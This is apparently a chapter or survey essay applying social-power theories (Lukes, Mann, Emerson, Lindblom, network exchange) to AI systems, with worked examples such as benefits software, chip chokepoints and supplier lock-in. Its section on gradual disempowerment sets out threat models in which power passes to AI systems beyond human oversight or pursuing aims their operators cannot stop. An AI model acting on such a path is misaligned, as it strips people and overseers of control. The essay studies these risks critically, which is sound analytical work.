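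The company's records could show how much the forecasting skill contributes if the company moved the same number of workers at random in some warehouses and followed the system's predictions in others. If union activity fell equally in both groups, the power would come from the company's authority over shifts. Any further fall in the warehouses that used the predictions would be due to the forecasting. Tumin and Edelmann similarly write that forecasts have limited power if they "merely decorate a report" and more if they feed into alerts and automatic responses. That would fit the idea that ability and position multiply each other's effects, although their paper has no data to test it.

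### Whose wants are they?

The main objection to Lukes is that distinguishing a person's own wants from those someone else has shaped requires a theory of that person's real interests. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that such a theory lets researchers accuse anyone who disagrees with them of "false class consciousness". He also pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many alternatives that didn't happen, and asked how an outsider could say which ones mattered. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either power has held them back or the theory is wrong, and the researcher can't tell which.

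In the 1974 essay Lukes replied that power may be present even where it is hard to prove. He also argued that B, rather than the researcher or the powerful party, determines what B's interests are, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of A's power. Evidence can come from what people do when the pressure lifts, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. A similar test for AI would be to take away the writing assistant for a few months and see whether people's opinions drift back. Neither result would be conclusive, because opinions that stay put may have been changed for good or never changed at all, and opinions that move may reflect some other influence that has taken the assistant's place.

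An encyclopedia article, Lukes (2012), sets out rival explanations of why people seem to accept their situation. James Scott held that they often only pretend to, and voice their dissent where the powerful can't hear it. Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, in which people come to want only what they think they can get. These explanations lead to different predictions about staff who seem to accept an AI system. If they are only pretending, an anonymous survey should reveal it. If they have adapted, they may want something else once they have a real alternative. A third possibility is that the system has misled them, in which case correcting the information should change their minds.

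Lukes has also changed what he means by power. In 1974, A had power over B only if A affected B in a way contrary to B's interests. By 2025 he was describing social power as the capacity to secure other people's compliance, whether or not it works to their disadvantage. This change removes much of the objection's force. Under the newer definition, the bypass experiment could show, without a theory of the letter-writers' real interests, that the assistant had given someone power over them. Showing that the power harmed them would still require such a theory. The experiment also wouldn't settle the case in which the assistant gives a writer a good argument she hadn't thought of. In 1974 Lukes was inclined to say both that rational persuasion is a form of power, because A causes B to change course, and that it isn't, because B freely accepts A's reasons.

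These tests are also hard to run because each needs people whom the system has not influenced. Crenson could compare Gary with neighboring East Chicago, but if nearly everyone already writes with the same assistant, researchers may struggle to find a comparison group.

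## Which social organisations could give an AI system power?

When an insurer's AI system rejects a claim, the customer doesn't get the money because the insurer controls the bank account it would come from and a court would probably uphold the policy's small print. The rejection would have no effect without the insurer and the courts.

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1986) builds a theory of history around social organisations and distinguishes four sources of power. *Ideological power* comes from organisations that supply meaning, norms and rituals, such as churches. *Economic power* comes from organising how people produce, distribute and consume goods. *Military power* comes from organising lethal violence. *Political power* comes from regulating a territory from a centre, which Mann thinks only states do.

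An actor can have resources without the social organisation needed to turn them into power. Until recently an army could carry enough food for a march of only 50 to 60 miles, according to the P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann*. A general who wanted to go further had to live off the countryside, however many soldiers he had. Similarly, a company with a thousand copies of a capable model has little economic power until it also has customers, contracts and a way of getting paid.

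Mann also denies that a society is a single whole. His four kinds of network overlap but don't share borders. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2012) picks out this point as especially persuasive in *The Sources of Social Power*, a blog post about teaching Mann's book. A shopkeeper in Lyon may pay taxes to the French state, take payments through an American card company and belong to a church run from Rome. Similarly, an AI system that ranks videos may reach fifty countries and have no influence on a court in any of them, so there is no single answer to how powerful an AI system is "in society".

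### Three pairs of terms

The third volume of Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not, which is nearly Dahl's definition. It separates *extensive* power, which organises many people over a large area, from *intensive* power, which gets a high level of commitment from the people involved. A video site's ranking system reaches many people but may hold each viewer's attention for only a few minutes, while a scheduling system in one warehouse reaches 200 people and can shape every hour of their working day.

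*Authoritative* power works through commands that people knowingly obey, while *diffused* power spreads without commands, as market prices do. An AI system that dispatches ambulances has authoritative power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) gives the example of job applicants who reword their CVs to get past automated screening. These applicants are responding to diffused power, since nobody has told them to reword anything.

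The last pair applies to states. Mann (1984) objected that in the main theories of the state, it had no significant power of its own. He distinguished *despotic* power, which rulers exercise over society, from *infrastructural* power, which the state exercises through society by reaching into everyday life and carrying out its decisions there. In his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann, Schroeder sorts states by how much of each power they have.

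| | Little infrastructural power | Much infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Little despotic power | Feudal states | Modern democracies |
| Much despotic power | Ancient empires and absolute monarchies | Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

An AI system that compares every tax return with bank records adds to a state's infrastructural power. If the president can use it to freeze an opponent's accounts without asking a court, it also adds to despotic power. The model could be identical in both cases. The difference is whose consent the president needs, which a test of the model's abilities would not reveal.

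### Why people obey, and where new powers come from

Mann argues that people often obey because they lack a collective organisation through which to resist, even if nobody has changed what they want. He calls this *organizational outflanking*. For example, 5,000 delivery riders might all think their pay formula is unfair. A rider who refuses a job alone loses the money, and the app offers the job to someone else. Refusing together would work better, but the riders would first have to find one another, agree on a demand and support those who run out of cash. They keep working because they have no organisation that connects them to each other, while the company already has one that connects it to every rider.

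In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, Domhoff (2012) uses the same idea to explain why class conflict has been important only in certain periods, such as ancient Greece, early Rome and modern capitalism. Owners were well organised for much of Western history, while people without property usually found it very hard to organise. Difficulty organising is therefore another possible reason, besides those Lukes gives, why people seem to accept their situation. If the 5,000 riders could not organise, there would be no strike even if an anonymous survey found that all of them were angry.

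The company could use AI to set a separate rate for each rider, so the riders would have no common rate to object to. The riders could use it to translate messages between the twelve languages they speak. A better model would help both sides more, though the riders would still need a strike fund.

Mann's second mechanism explains how new powers start. Established organisations never control everything, so there are gaps within and between them. People pursuing their own goals form connections in these gaps. If the connections prove useful, more people join, and eventually the older organisations have to adapt to a network they did not plan. Mann calls this *interstitial* emergence. A new religion can grow this way by drawing converts from many existing networks. The process may also be slow and technical. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, and Mann notes that hundreds of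 designers improved it piecemeal over the next 150 years.

An office could give an AI system power in the same way. Suppose a council's housing and benefits departments keep separate records, and staff start using an AI assistant to reconcile them. After two years, the assistant's notes are the only complete record of many families, and both departments consult them before acting. Nobody decided to give the assistant authority over housing. By the swap test, much of its power comes from its position, because another competent assistant with the same notes would have about as much. But the gap between the departments' records had existed for years, and staff could fill it only once an assistant was good enough to match them. So a system's ability affects which gaps it can fill, even if the gap explains most of the resulting power.

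### Holding a source of power or serving those who hold it

An actor holds one of Mann's sources of social power if it controls the organisation through which that power works, including the organisation's purpose and who may act in its name. An AI system can do important work inside an organisation without holding a source of power in this sense.

Mann makes a similar distinction in his reply to Schroeder, who had argued that science is an autonomous structure of modern societies, alongside the market and the state. Mann replied that science greatly increases *collective* power, which people gain by cooperating, but has very little *distributive* power, which some people exercise over others. For example, scientists made nuclear power possible, but governments, companies and armed forces decided what to do with it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Mann attributes science's limited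 distributive power to the fact that scientists rarely try to command anyone, whereas some AI systems regularly issue instructions.

Banks provide an economic example. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list fraud-detection systems that freeze accounts among the AI systems that can act without a person reviewing each case. The system flags a payment as suspicious and blocks the account, but the bank's managers still decide how much suspicion is enough, how a customer can appeal and whether to keep the software. The managers' control may make no difference to a customer whose rent has bounced, and the system does have power over her in Dahl's sense. But the bank holds the economic power, because the system can't lend the money to somebody else or move the bank's customers to another bank.

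The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a useful test of ideological power, because the AI chose its own arguments and wrote every reply. But the researchers chose the proposals and supplied the audience, and most of the effect later faded. As Schroeder reads Mann, an ideology has no effect unless a network or organisation carries it. A church has followers who meet every week, while the AI had only one conversation. A social media platform does have a lasting network, and its ranking system comes closer to ideological power because it determines which posts each user sees. But the company that owns the platform decides what the ranking should aim for, such as more time on the site, and can change it.

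Military uses are harder to judge. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention intelligence and data that feed into targeting systems. In a hypothetical case, an AI system searches 10,000 drone images and shows an officer the 40 that seem to contain artillery. The system determines which images the officer sees, which is agenda control, while the officer decides whether to fire and the government decides whether to fight. If the officer has twenty seconds per image and approves everything, the system in effect picks the targets. But it doesn't recruit, feed or pay the soldiers, so it would not hold military power in Mann's sense.

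Mann first defined military power in terms of coercion, then narrowed it to lethal violence after realising that the first definition might cover threatening a worker with dismissal. Under the narrower definition, an AI system that fires people or shuts down a payments network without killing anybody has no military power.

Governments have given AI systems different amounts of discretion. In the Swiss refugee trial published in 2026, the algorithm recommended where people should live and placement officers made the decision. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leavers' exams and let an algorithm assign their grades. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount that the algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools. The government could still take away the algorithm's authority, and after a public outcry it did so and used teachers' assessments instead.

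Another British system has lasted longer. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that the Department for Work and Pensions used software that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest a flag, because frontline staff relied on the software's opaque output themselves. Criticism in 2024 led the department to pause parts of the system, but its underlying logic remained part of how the department worked. The exam algorithm was used for one task in one summer, and teachers could replace it. The department still held political power over the benefits software, but would have found it harder to remove because officials process benefits every week and had organised their work around the flags.

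All of these systems serve the organisations that use them. This is partly because Mann defines the sources of power as organisations of people, and a tool inside such an organisation can hardly control it. The British systems also did much narrower jobs than AI agents now do. An AI system would come closer to holding a source of power if it could hire people, spend money and change its own instructions, and if its nominal owners could no longer redirect it.

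### Five kinds of power instead of four

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite Mann but use a different list. They argue that some AI systems now serve as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, states and businesses, and that each of the four can exercise five kinds of power. *Economic* power allocates resources. *Epistemic* power controls data and what counts as fact, while *narrative* power shapes how people interpret the facts. *Authoritative* power rests on people accepting an actor's right to decide, and *physical* power applies force or restricts movement.

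Dividing power over information into epistemic and narrative power is useful for analysing AI. A system that compiles crime statistics has epistemic power, and one that writes the newspaper story about them has narrative power. An auditor would check the statistics against police records and the story for slant. Mann's single category of ideology fits the statistics badly, because he associates ideology with beliefs that nobody can test scientifically.

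The other changes allow more AI systems to count as having power. In Mann's theory only a state has political power, so a company's hiring system has none. In *The Digital Gorilla*, the same system has authoritative power if applicants and managers accept its decisions. An automatic gate that keeps a lorry out of a port also has physical power, even though it involves no lethal violence. Two people using these different theories could therefore agree on every fact about the gate but disagree about whether it has one of the listed kinds of power.

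Authoritative power depends on legitimacy, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues consider an AI system's legitimacy fragile because all of it comes from the people and institutions that design, use and rely on the system. An algorithm that loses people's trust can't win it back as a minister can, by explaining a mistake, apologising and promising reforms, so the people responsible for it have to repair or replace it. The exam grades fit this account, but the benefits software fits it less well. It kept part of its role after the criticism, apparently because the department had come to rely on it.

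### Turning one kind of power into another

Domhoff argues that any of Mann's four kinds of power can turn into any other. Wealth buys political influence in the United States, for example, and he suggests that religious power generated military power in the Iranian revolution of 1979. Following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, he compares power to energy, which also changes form. But the results are harder to predict for power than for energy. A billionaire can't calculate how many votes a donation will produce the way a physicist can calculate how much heat they will get from a given amount of electricity, and the candidate may lose despite the money.

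Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI's epistemic power amplifies the other kinds. Whoever controls the data gets better market intelligence, chooses which evidence policymakers see, and supplies the information for military targeting.

AI could also convert economic and military power into political power by replacing labour, even if the AI systems held none of that power themselves. A company that automates most of its jobs pays less in wages, so more of its income goes to its owners, who can spend it on lobbying and election campaigns. Its remaining workers can do less damage by going on strike. If software and drones replace clerks and soldiers, a leader who wants to ignore an election result depends on fewer people who might refuse to help.

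This would make outflanking worse. The 5,000 riders lack an organisation, but they could stop deliveries if they built one. Once drones make the deliveries, even a perfectly organised strike would not stop them. The argument depends on the assumptions that AI can do nearly all of the work, that it obeys its owners and that no new jobs give workers comparable leverage. Earlier technologies usually did create new jobs. Voters could also tax the owners while elections still work, so the order in which these changes happen matters a lot.

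The account that treats information as the main route to power suggests watching who supplies the facts that officials and generals use, while the account that treats labour as the main route suggests watching who could still stop an organisation by refusing to work.

### Are the four sources really separate?

Critics have long complained that Mann's categories overlap. The historian Perry Anderson argued that the state has no distinctive power, because its power rests on a mixture of force and belief. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi objected to separating political from military power, because physical force backs the law.

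Mann replied to Anderson that the power of landlords and capitalists also rests on such a mixture. He added that states, once they exist, have effects of their own, such as confining much of social life within their borders. He replied to Poggi that most states rarely use lethal force on their own people, and that many armed groups have no state. But he accepted that the sources of power sometimes fuse, as economic and political power did in the Soviet Union. Domhoff's website, Who Rules America, quotes Mann's phrase for this mixing, "the promiscuity of organizations and functions".

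The sources are also difficult to compare. Mann describes economic power as gradual and persistent, ideological power as erratic, military power as sudden and political power as tied to territory. They have no common unit for measuring a state's army against a church's sermons. Mann nevertheless set out to discover whether one source was ultimately decisive, and by 2012 he thought that probably none was. He could still generalise about particular periods, for example that military power was important when Europeans conquered other continents.

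These problems affect any claim that an AI system "has" economic or political power. When the benefits software flagged a claim, a state was regulating its citizens and somebody's income was at stake. Recording the flag as both political and economic power would count one decision twice. *The Digital Gorilla* risks this double counting because its table of powers has an entry for AI under all five headings, and the same data can contribute to several of them. There is also no way to add up a system's scores under the headings and compare the total with another system's.

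A narrower claim avoids both problems, for example that a particular bank's system can freeze an account for two days unless a manager overrules it. This claim identifies the organisation, the decision and the person who can reverse it, and the bank's records could show how often managers overrule the system.

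## Does being hard to replace give an AI system power?

Delivery riders can win a strike because the company needs them, and they lose that leverage once drones can do the job. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this idea. He proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba

B depends more on A the more B wants what A supplies, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, given the expense and effort of switching. Emerson left the question of exactly how need and alternatives combine to later research. He defined power as the amount of resistance A could overcome, so his definition, like Weber's, includes power that nobody is using.

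One of Emerson's examples involves two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. Neither can boss the other around, because each would lose their only playmate. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Because A now has another playmate, Emerson predicts that B will agree to A's suggestions more often, although A has not become any cleverer or more fun. He also reports experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about it, and less when other groups would accept them.

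Emerson concluded that personal skills have no place in a general theory of power, because a skill that matters in one relation may be useless in another. But ability still affects power by making someone harder to replace. Emerson asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he favoured the second answer. Good pitchers are hard to find because few people can pitch well. For an AI system, this means that power depends on how far its ability exceeds that of the next best system. A model can lose power when a competitor releases an equally good one, even if its own weights haven't changed.

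### An accounting firm with one supplier

Suppose an accounting firm prepares its clients' tax returns with one company's AI model. The firm gains £900,000 a year from the model after paying for it. It would gain £800,000 a year from a rival's model, but rebuilding its software and retraining its staff for the switch would cost £250,000. (These numbers are invented.) If the firm looks only one year ahead, it would lose £350,000 by switching, so the supplier could raise its price by nearly that much before the firm left.

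The loss has two parts. If V is the yearly value of the current model, V′ the yearly value of the best alternative and S the cost of switching, then

loss from switching = (V − V′) + S = £100,000 + £250,000

The £100,000 comes from the difference in ability between the models, and the £250,000 comes from embeddedness, because the firm has arranged its work around one of them. Over one year, embeddedness therefore accounts for most of the firm's dependence. Over five years, the firm would pay S once but lose the difference in value five times, so ability would account for £500,000 and embeddedness for £250,000. But the rival might catch up in that time, and the firm might build more of its work around the current model. Both changes would increase embeddedness's share of the dependence.

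If there were no rival, the firm's only alternative would be to do without the model, and the supplier could charge nearly £900,000 more. The firm's need for the model limits how much the supplier can charge, and the firm's alternatives determine how close to that limit the price can get.

In Emerson's theory, the weaker party can restore the balance in four ways. One is to want less of what the stronger party provides. If the firm stopped promising clients a finished tax return within an hour, it would need the model less, though it might lose the clients who liked that promise.

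The firm could also find alternatives, for example by running a second supplier's model on a tenth of its returns or by keeping enough trained staff to cope for a month. Emerson compares this with home builders who all borrow from one lender and would welcome a new one. But the firm has to pay for the spare capacity even in years when nothing goes wrong.

The accounting firm could also make the supplier want its business more, which Emerson called giving status. A group's most valued members are often the ones who could most easily leave, so the group gives them prestige, which is easy to give and makes them want to stay. The firm could let the supplier present it as a model customer, or offer to test new products. This is unlikely to work on a supplier with a million other customers.

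Finally, the firm could join with others to take away the supplier's alternatives. If 400 accounting firms negotiate as one, the supplier can no longer treat the loss of a customer as minor. Emerson saw Marx's call for workers to unite as an example of the same operation.

Emerson distinguished all four from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Suppose the supplier demands the clients' tax records to train its next model, and the firm's partners decide that privacy matters less than they had thought. They will feel better about the arrangement, but the firm will be just as dependent on the supplier as before.

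### When nobody makes a threat

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has power over governments even when it demands nothing. A government depends on companies for jobs and growth but can't order them to invest. If it announces a reform that owners dislike, each owner may separately decide to put off building a factory. Unemployment rises, voters blame the government, and the government drops the reform. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because it punishes reform automatically, without anyone having to intend it. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom* points out that his case that corporations have privileged power is logically separate from his case that they fit "oddly" with democratic theory. Evidence about investment therefore bears mainly on the claim about power.

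In 1988, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a formal model to examine how tightly dependence on private investment constrains a government. They found that, with the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But owners may still invest less while they wait for a policy to take effect, even if it would do no harm once in force.

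An example simpler than their full model shows how both can be true. An owner has £100 of profit and can spend it now or invest it and have £110 next year. The government puts a 30% tax on whatever owners take out to spend. If the tax is permanent, the owner can spend £70 now or £77 next year. Waiting still pays 10%, as it would without the tax, so the owner has no new reason to stop investing. If the tax starts only next year, the choice is between £100 now and £77 later, and the owner will probably spend the money now.

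So a country that wants to tax AI companies may have more freedom than Lindblom's argument suggests, but it could lose a lot of investment if it spends three years debating the tax. The example leaves out the possibility that owners move their money abroad, which would leave a small country with less freedom than a large one.

Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, took a broader view of structural power, dividing it among four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. Whoever shapes these decides, for example, who gets protection, what people make, who gets credit and who has access to which ideas. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) applies Strange's theory to AI and places power in the control of finance, cloud platforms, supply chains and standards, as well as in the ownership of models. On this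 view, a country can use AI in every school and hospital and still have little say over the terms of its use. Herrera illustrates the framework with Spain and Chile and describes its claims as conceptual, so they have not yet been tested.

Herrera also says that a technology becomes infrastructure when people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. This is close to embeddedness, and a mediocre system could meet all three conditions.

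Pepper Culpepper's work shows that structural power can also be deliberate. In 2014 he and Raphael Reinke compared the bank rescues of the 2008 financial crisis. The British government wanted all the large banks to take part in its plan, but HSBC could refuse because it earned most of its revenue outside Britain. The large American banks could not defy their government because their future income depended on the American market. Emerson's equation would predict this difference, since only HSBC had an alternative to its home market.

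Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen then described *platform power* in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). This power comes from consumers and belongs to large companies that set the terms on which many people get goods, services and information. Politicians tend to defer to such companies. In the Good Authority interview *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Thelen describes how these companies go well beyond lobbying and campaign contributions by mobilising their users. Google, for instance, used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would have made it pay for news.

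An AI company could do the same. Suppose 20 million people in a country use its assistant every day, and one morning they all see a message that a proposed law may end the service. They would be upset partly because the assistant is capable and partly out of habit, since people may stay attached to an assistant that knows their affairs even when a rival is just as good. But the company decides whether to send the message, so it holds the political power.

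### Chips, clouds and models

Companies that supply many others can also become tools of governments. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that global networks of finance and information tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off from it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Governments have used SWIFT, a Belgian organisation that carries messages between banks, in both ways. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

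According to Farrell and Newman, a government can use a hub as a weapon only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions and norms that allow such use. A company may therefore own a hub while a government decides whom the company can serve. A government whose courts forbid mass surveillance may be unable to exploit a hub on its own territory.

In chip-making, technical ability and legal authority can belong to different parties. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew a licence for ASML to ship one of them to China. The Chinese buyer had no other supplier because of ASML's technical skill, but the Dutch government had the authority to stop the sale, and the United States had influence over the Dutch government.

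AI services have several layers of this kind, and authority over each allows different things.

| Layer | What someone with authority over it could see | What they could deny | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who buys them and how many | Future deliveries | Chips already installed keep working |
| Cloud services | Who rents computing power and how much | Computing power, at short notice | Customers may have their own data centres |
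| Access to a model | Potentially, users' questions and the answers | Use of the model, at short notice | Customers may have a downloaded model |

Suppose a Spanish bank answers customers' questions with a model that a company runs in California. If American law allowed it, American authorities could demand the records or order the company to stop serving the bank. Spain could fine the company but would find it hard to keep the model running. If the bank downloads the same model and runs it on its own computers in Madrid, American authorities can no longer get the records or shut off the model through the company. The model's position has changed, but its ability has not. The United States could still restrict the bank's next purchase of chips, but that would take much longer to affect the bank.

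Switching suppliers may reduce a customer's dependence less than it seems to. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that large technology companies are consolidating control over the whole supply chain, including energy, chips, computing power, models and software tools. The big cloud companies used to deal with other firms through ordinary contracts, but now they partner with, invest in and buy companies at every layer. A bank that switches from one model to another might therefore still depend on the same company's cloud. Vertesi and colleagues also note that the second Trump administration has promoted exports of American AI technology, which could bring more foreign customers within reach of American law.

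Some of these companies depend heavily on each other. Vertesi and colleagues call Microsoft and OpenAI "frenemies", a term they take from Tan and Thelen. Emerson held that two parties who need each other equally can each exert great control over the other, even if neither dominates, so he would not have expected the two companies' power to cancel out.

Vertesi and colleagues go further and argue that debates about what AI is or can do are "decoys" that draw attention away from the people who fund and build it. Ownership does deserve more attention than it usually gets when people focus on a model's test scores. But an account of dependence also has to include ability, because the bank can't tell whether it has a real alternative without comparing what the models can do.

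### What happens when institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of dependence to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer their economies and governments explicitly, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because institutions can't function without human work and thought and so have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. They suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

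Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American national income for over a century, while consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, without substantial redistribution less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot. The closest thing to a test of this argument is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such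 governments can be more independent of their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Norway's history suggests a limit to this argument. Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. States may have first granted rights partly because they needed their citizens, but those rights may be able to last without that need. But oil only provides money, and Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI might replace all three, so no existing country is a full test of the argument.

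The government could try to remedy this by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result suggests this could be economically possible, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make people more dependent on the state. Emerson's measure of *power advantage*, which is A's power over B minus B's power over A, shows why. Suppose the government and its citizens each start with a dependence of 7 out of 10 on the other, so neither has an advantage. AI then reduces the government's dependence on citizens to 2, while benefit payments raise the citizens' dependence on the government to 9. The government now has an advantage of 7, and five of those points come from power that citizens have lost.

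AI systems can become hard to replace without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose customers to faster rivals, and states face similar pressure from other states. Young people may not train for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar series of small, sensible decisions, after which people have lost the skills to take back control and switching off AI would be as disruptive as switching off a power grid.

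### Who gains the power that people lose?

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a small group of people, the outcome most earlier work discussed. But they think a great deal of power could also pass to the AI systems themselves, because the systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Some systems might even effectively own themselves.

This second step needs a separate argument. If a government needs its citizens less, Emerson's equation implies that the citizens have less power over the government, but not that anything else has more. For an AI system to gain power over the government, the government has to depend on the system, and the system has to be able to press a demand that the government would resist.

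A city depends almost completely on its power grid, for example, but the grid makes no demands. Its owner or its engineers could threaten to cut off the supply. If none of them could cut it off without ruining themselves, the grid would still be hard to replace, but nobody would have gained power over the city.

Suppose a ministry replaces 3,000 benefits clerks with an AI system. The clerks can no longer strike or refuse to carry out an unlawful order. If the minister can instruct the system and could easily change suppliers, the minister has gained power. If only one company can run the system, some of the power goes to that company. The case for saying that the system itself has power would be strongest if it pursued aims that neither the minister nor the company had given it, and neither could stop it. Being hard to replace would help the system pursue those aims, but a system with no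 aims of its own could be just as hard to replace.

The ministry may also be stuck in the same way as the city. The minister might want the clerks back and the company might want to sell a simpler product, but both might fear losing out to competitors who keep automating. People would then have less control over the result even though no person or system had gained any.

People who use AI are likely to gain power before AI systems do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants can disempower their users, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI systems that work alone. In that case, a clerk would at first lose a job to another clerk who uses AI well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that AI can shift power between people without acting independently, even while doing exactly what its operators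 intend. It adds that concentrated power alone does not show that people have permanently lost control. Showing that would also require explaining why courts, elections and other ways of correcting mistakes had failed.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment are technologically deterministic. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and they show society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

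Emerson's theory supports part of this criticism, because it holds that an unbalanced relation leads to attempts to restore the balance. But these attempts don't always succeed, and AI could weaken the most familiar one, the strike, as it would for the delivery riders. Workers would need a wider coalition that could also restrict the use of AI, for example by passing a law. They would have a better chance while employers still need them, so the early conflict Jedlička expects could make a difference.

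The criticism is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could let governments stop protests early. But they do not work out when resistance would succeed. Jedlička does not estimate how likely it is to succeed either, but offers historical analogies as a guide to what might happen.

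*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, objects that taxes could support people who lose their jobs and that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The earlier *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to propose, draft and explain laws, and that a state that needs its citizens less would risk less by ignoring them. The two papers therefore disagree about whether people can still influence the state when they have nothing to withhold but their votes. Norway gives some support to the objection because it stayed democratic while earning large oil revenues, but its voters could still go on strike.

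Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking disempowerment by measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but not who had gained from it. In the benefits office, it would help to record what happens when the minister tries to reverse one of the system's decisions. If the change takes effect the same day, the clerks' lost power has probably gone to the minister. If the supplier refuses or demands a new contract first, at least some of it has gone to the supplier.

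## When does a position in a network bring power?

Emerson's equation covers two parties at a time, but the quality of a party's alternatives depends on who else wants the same partners. A supplier with a dozen possible customers is weak if all twelve have signed with somebody else. An analyst therefore needs to map the whole network, which consists of the parties, called *nodes*, and the links between them.

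A central position in a network is a fairly good sign of power when news or orders travel along the links, but it can be a very poor one when people are bargaining.

### Three ways to measure the middle

Take five people in a line, each linked only to the people next to them:

A1 – B1 – C – B2 – A2

Write Rᵢⱼ = 1 if persons i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. The simplest measure of centrality is *degree*, the number of links a person has:

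dᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

*Betweenness* measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. If gⱼₖ is the number of shortest paths between j and k, and gⱼₖ(i) is the number of those that pass through i, then

bᵢ = Σ gⱼₖ(i) / gⱼₖ

where the sum covers every pair of other people. The line has only one path between any two people, so this is a matter of counting. C lies between four pairs (A1 and B2, A1 and A2, B1 and B2, B1 and A2). B1 lies between A1 and each of the other three people, and B2 does the same for A2. Nobody needs to go through an A.

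*Eigenvector centrality* gives more credit for links to people who are themselves well connected. Each person's score is proportional to the sum of their neighbours' scores:

λeᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼeⱼ

Researchers usually set the constant λ to the largest value that makes the equations solvable, which is about 1.73 for this line. If C's score is set at 1, each B scores 0.87 and each A scores 0.50.

| | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality |
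|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Each B | 2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Each A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

C ranks first or ties for first on every measure. If the five people are passing on gossip, C does have the best position, because news from one end reaches the other only if C repeats it.

### One deal each

Now suppose the links are chances to do business. Each linked pair can divide 24 points between them however they like, but everyone may make only one deal per round. Five people can form at most two pairs, and there are three ways to do it:

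- A1 deals with B1 and A2 with B2, which leaves out C.
- A1 deals with B1 and C with B2, which leaves out A2.
- C deals with B1 and A2 with B2, which leaves out A1.

Both Bs find a partner every round. The two As and C compete for those two partners, so each round one of the three is excluded, meaning they end up without a deal.

Suppose everyone starts by splitting the points equally and C misses out. In the next round, C offers B1 13 points and keeps 11. Now A1 is in danger of getting nothing and offers 14. The Bs can gain without being clever or ruthless, just by accepting the better offer. In *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks*, Skvoretz and Zhang (1997) say the leading theories assume this mechanism, in which people who keep missing out lower their demands and people who always find a partner raise theirs.

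In theory, the bidding ends only when each B gets all 24 points. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains this with the idea of a stable outcome, in which no linked pair could both do better by dealing with each other instead. Suppose B1 gets 22 points in a deal with C, who keeps 2, while A1 has no deal. A1 could then offer B1 23 points and keep 1, and both would gain. The same thing can happen whenever an A or C keeps anything worth competing for, so no other split is stable.

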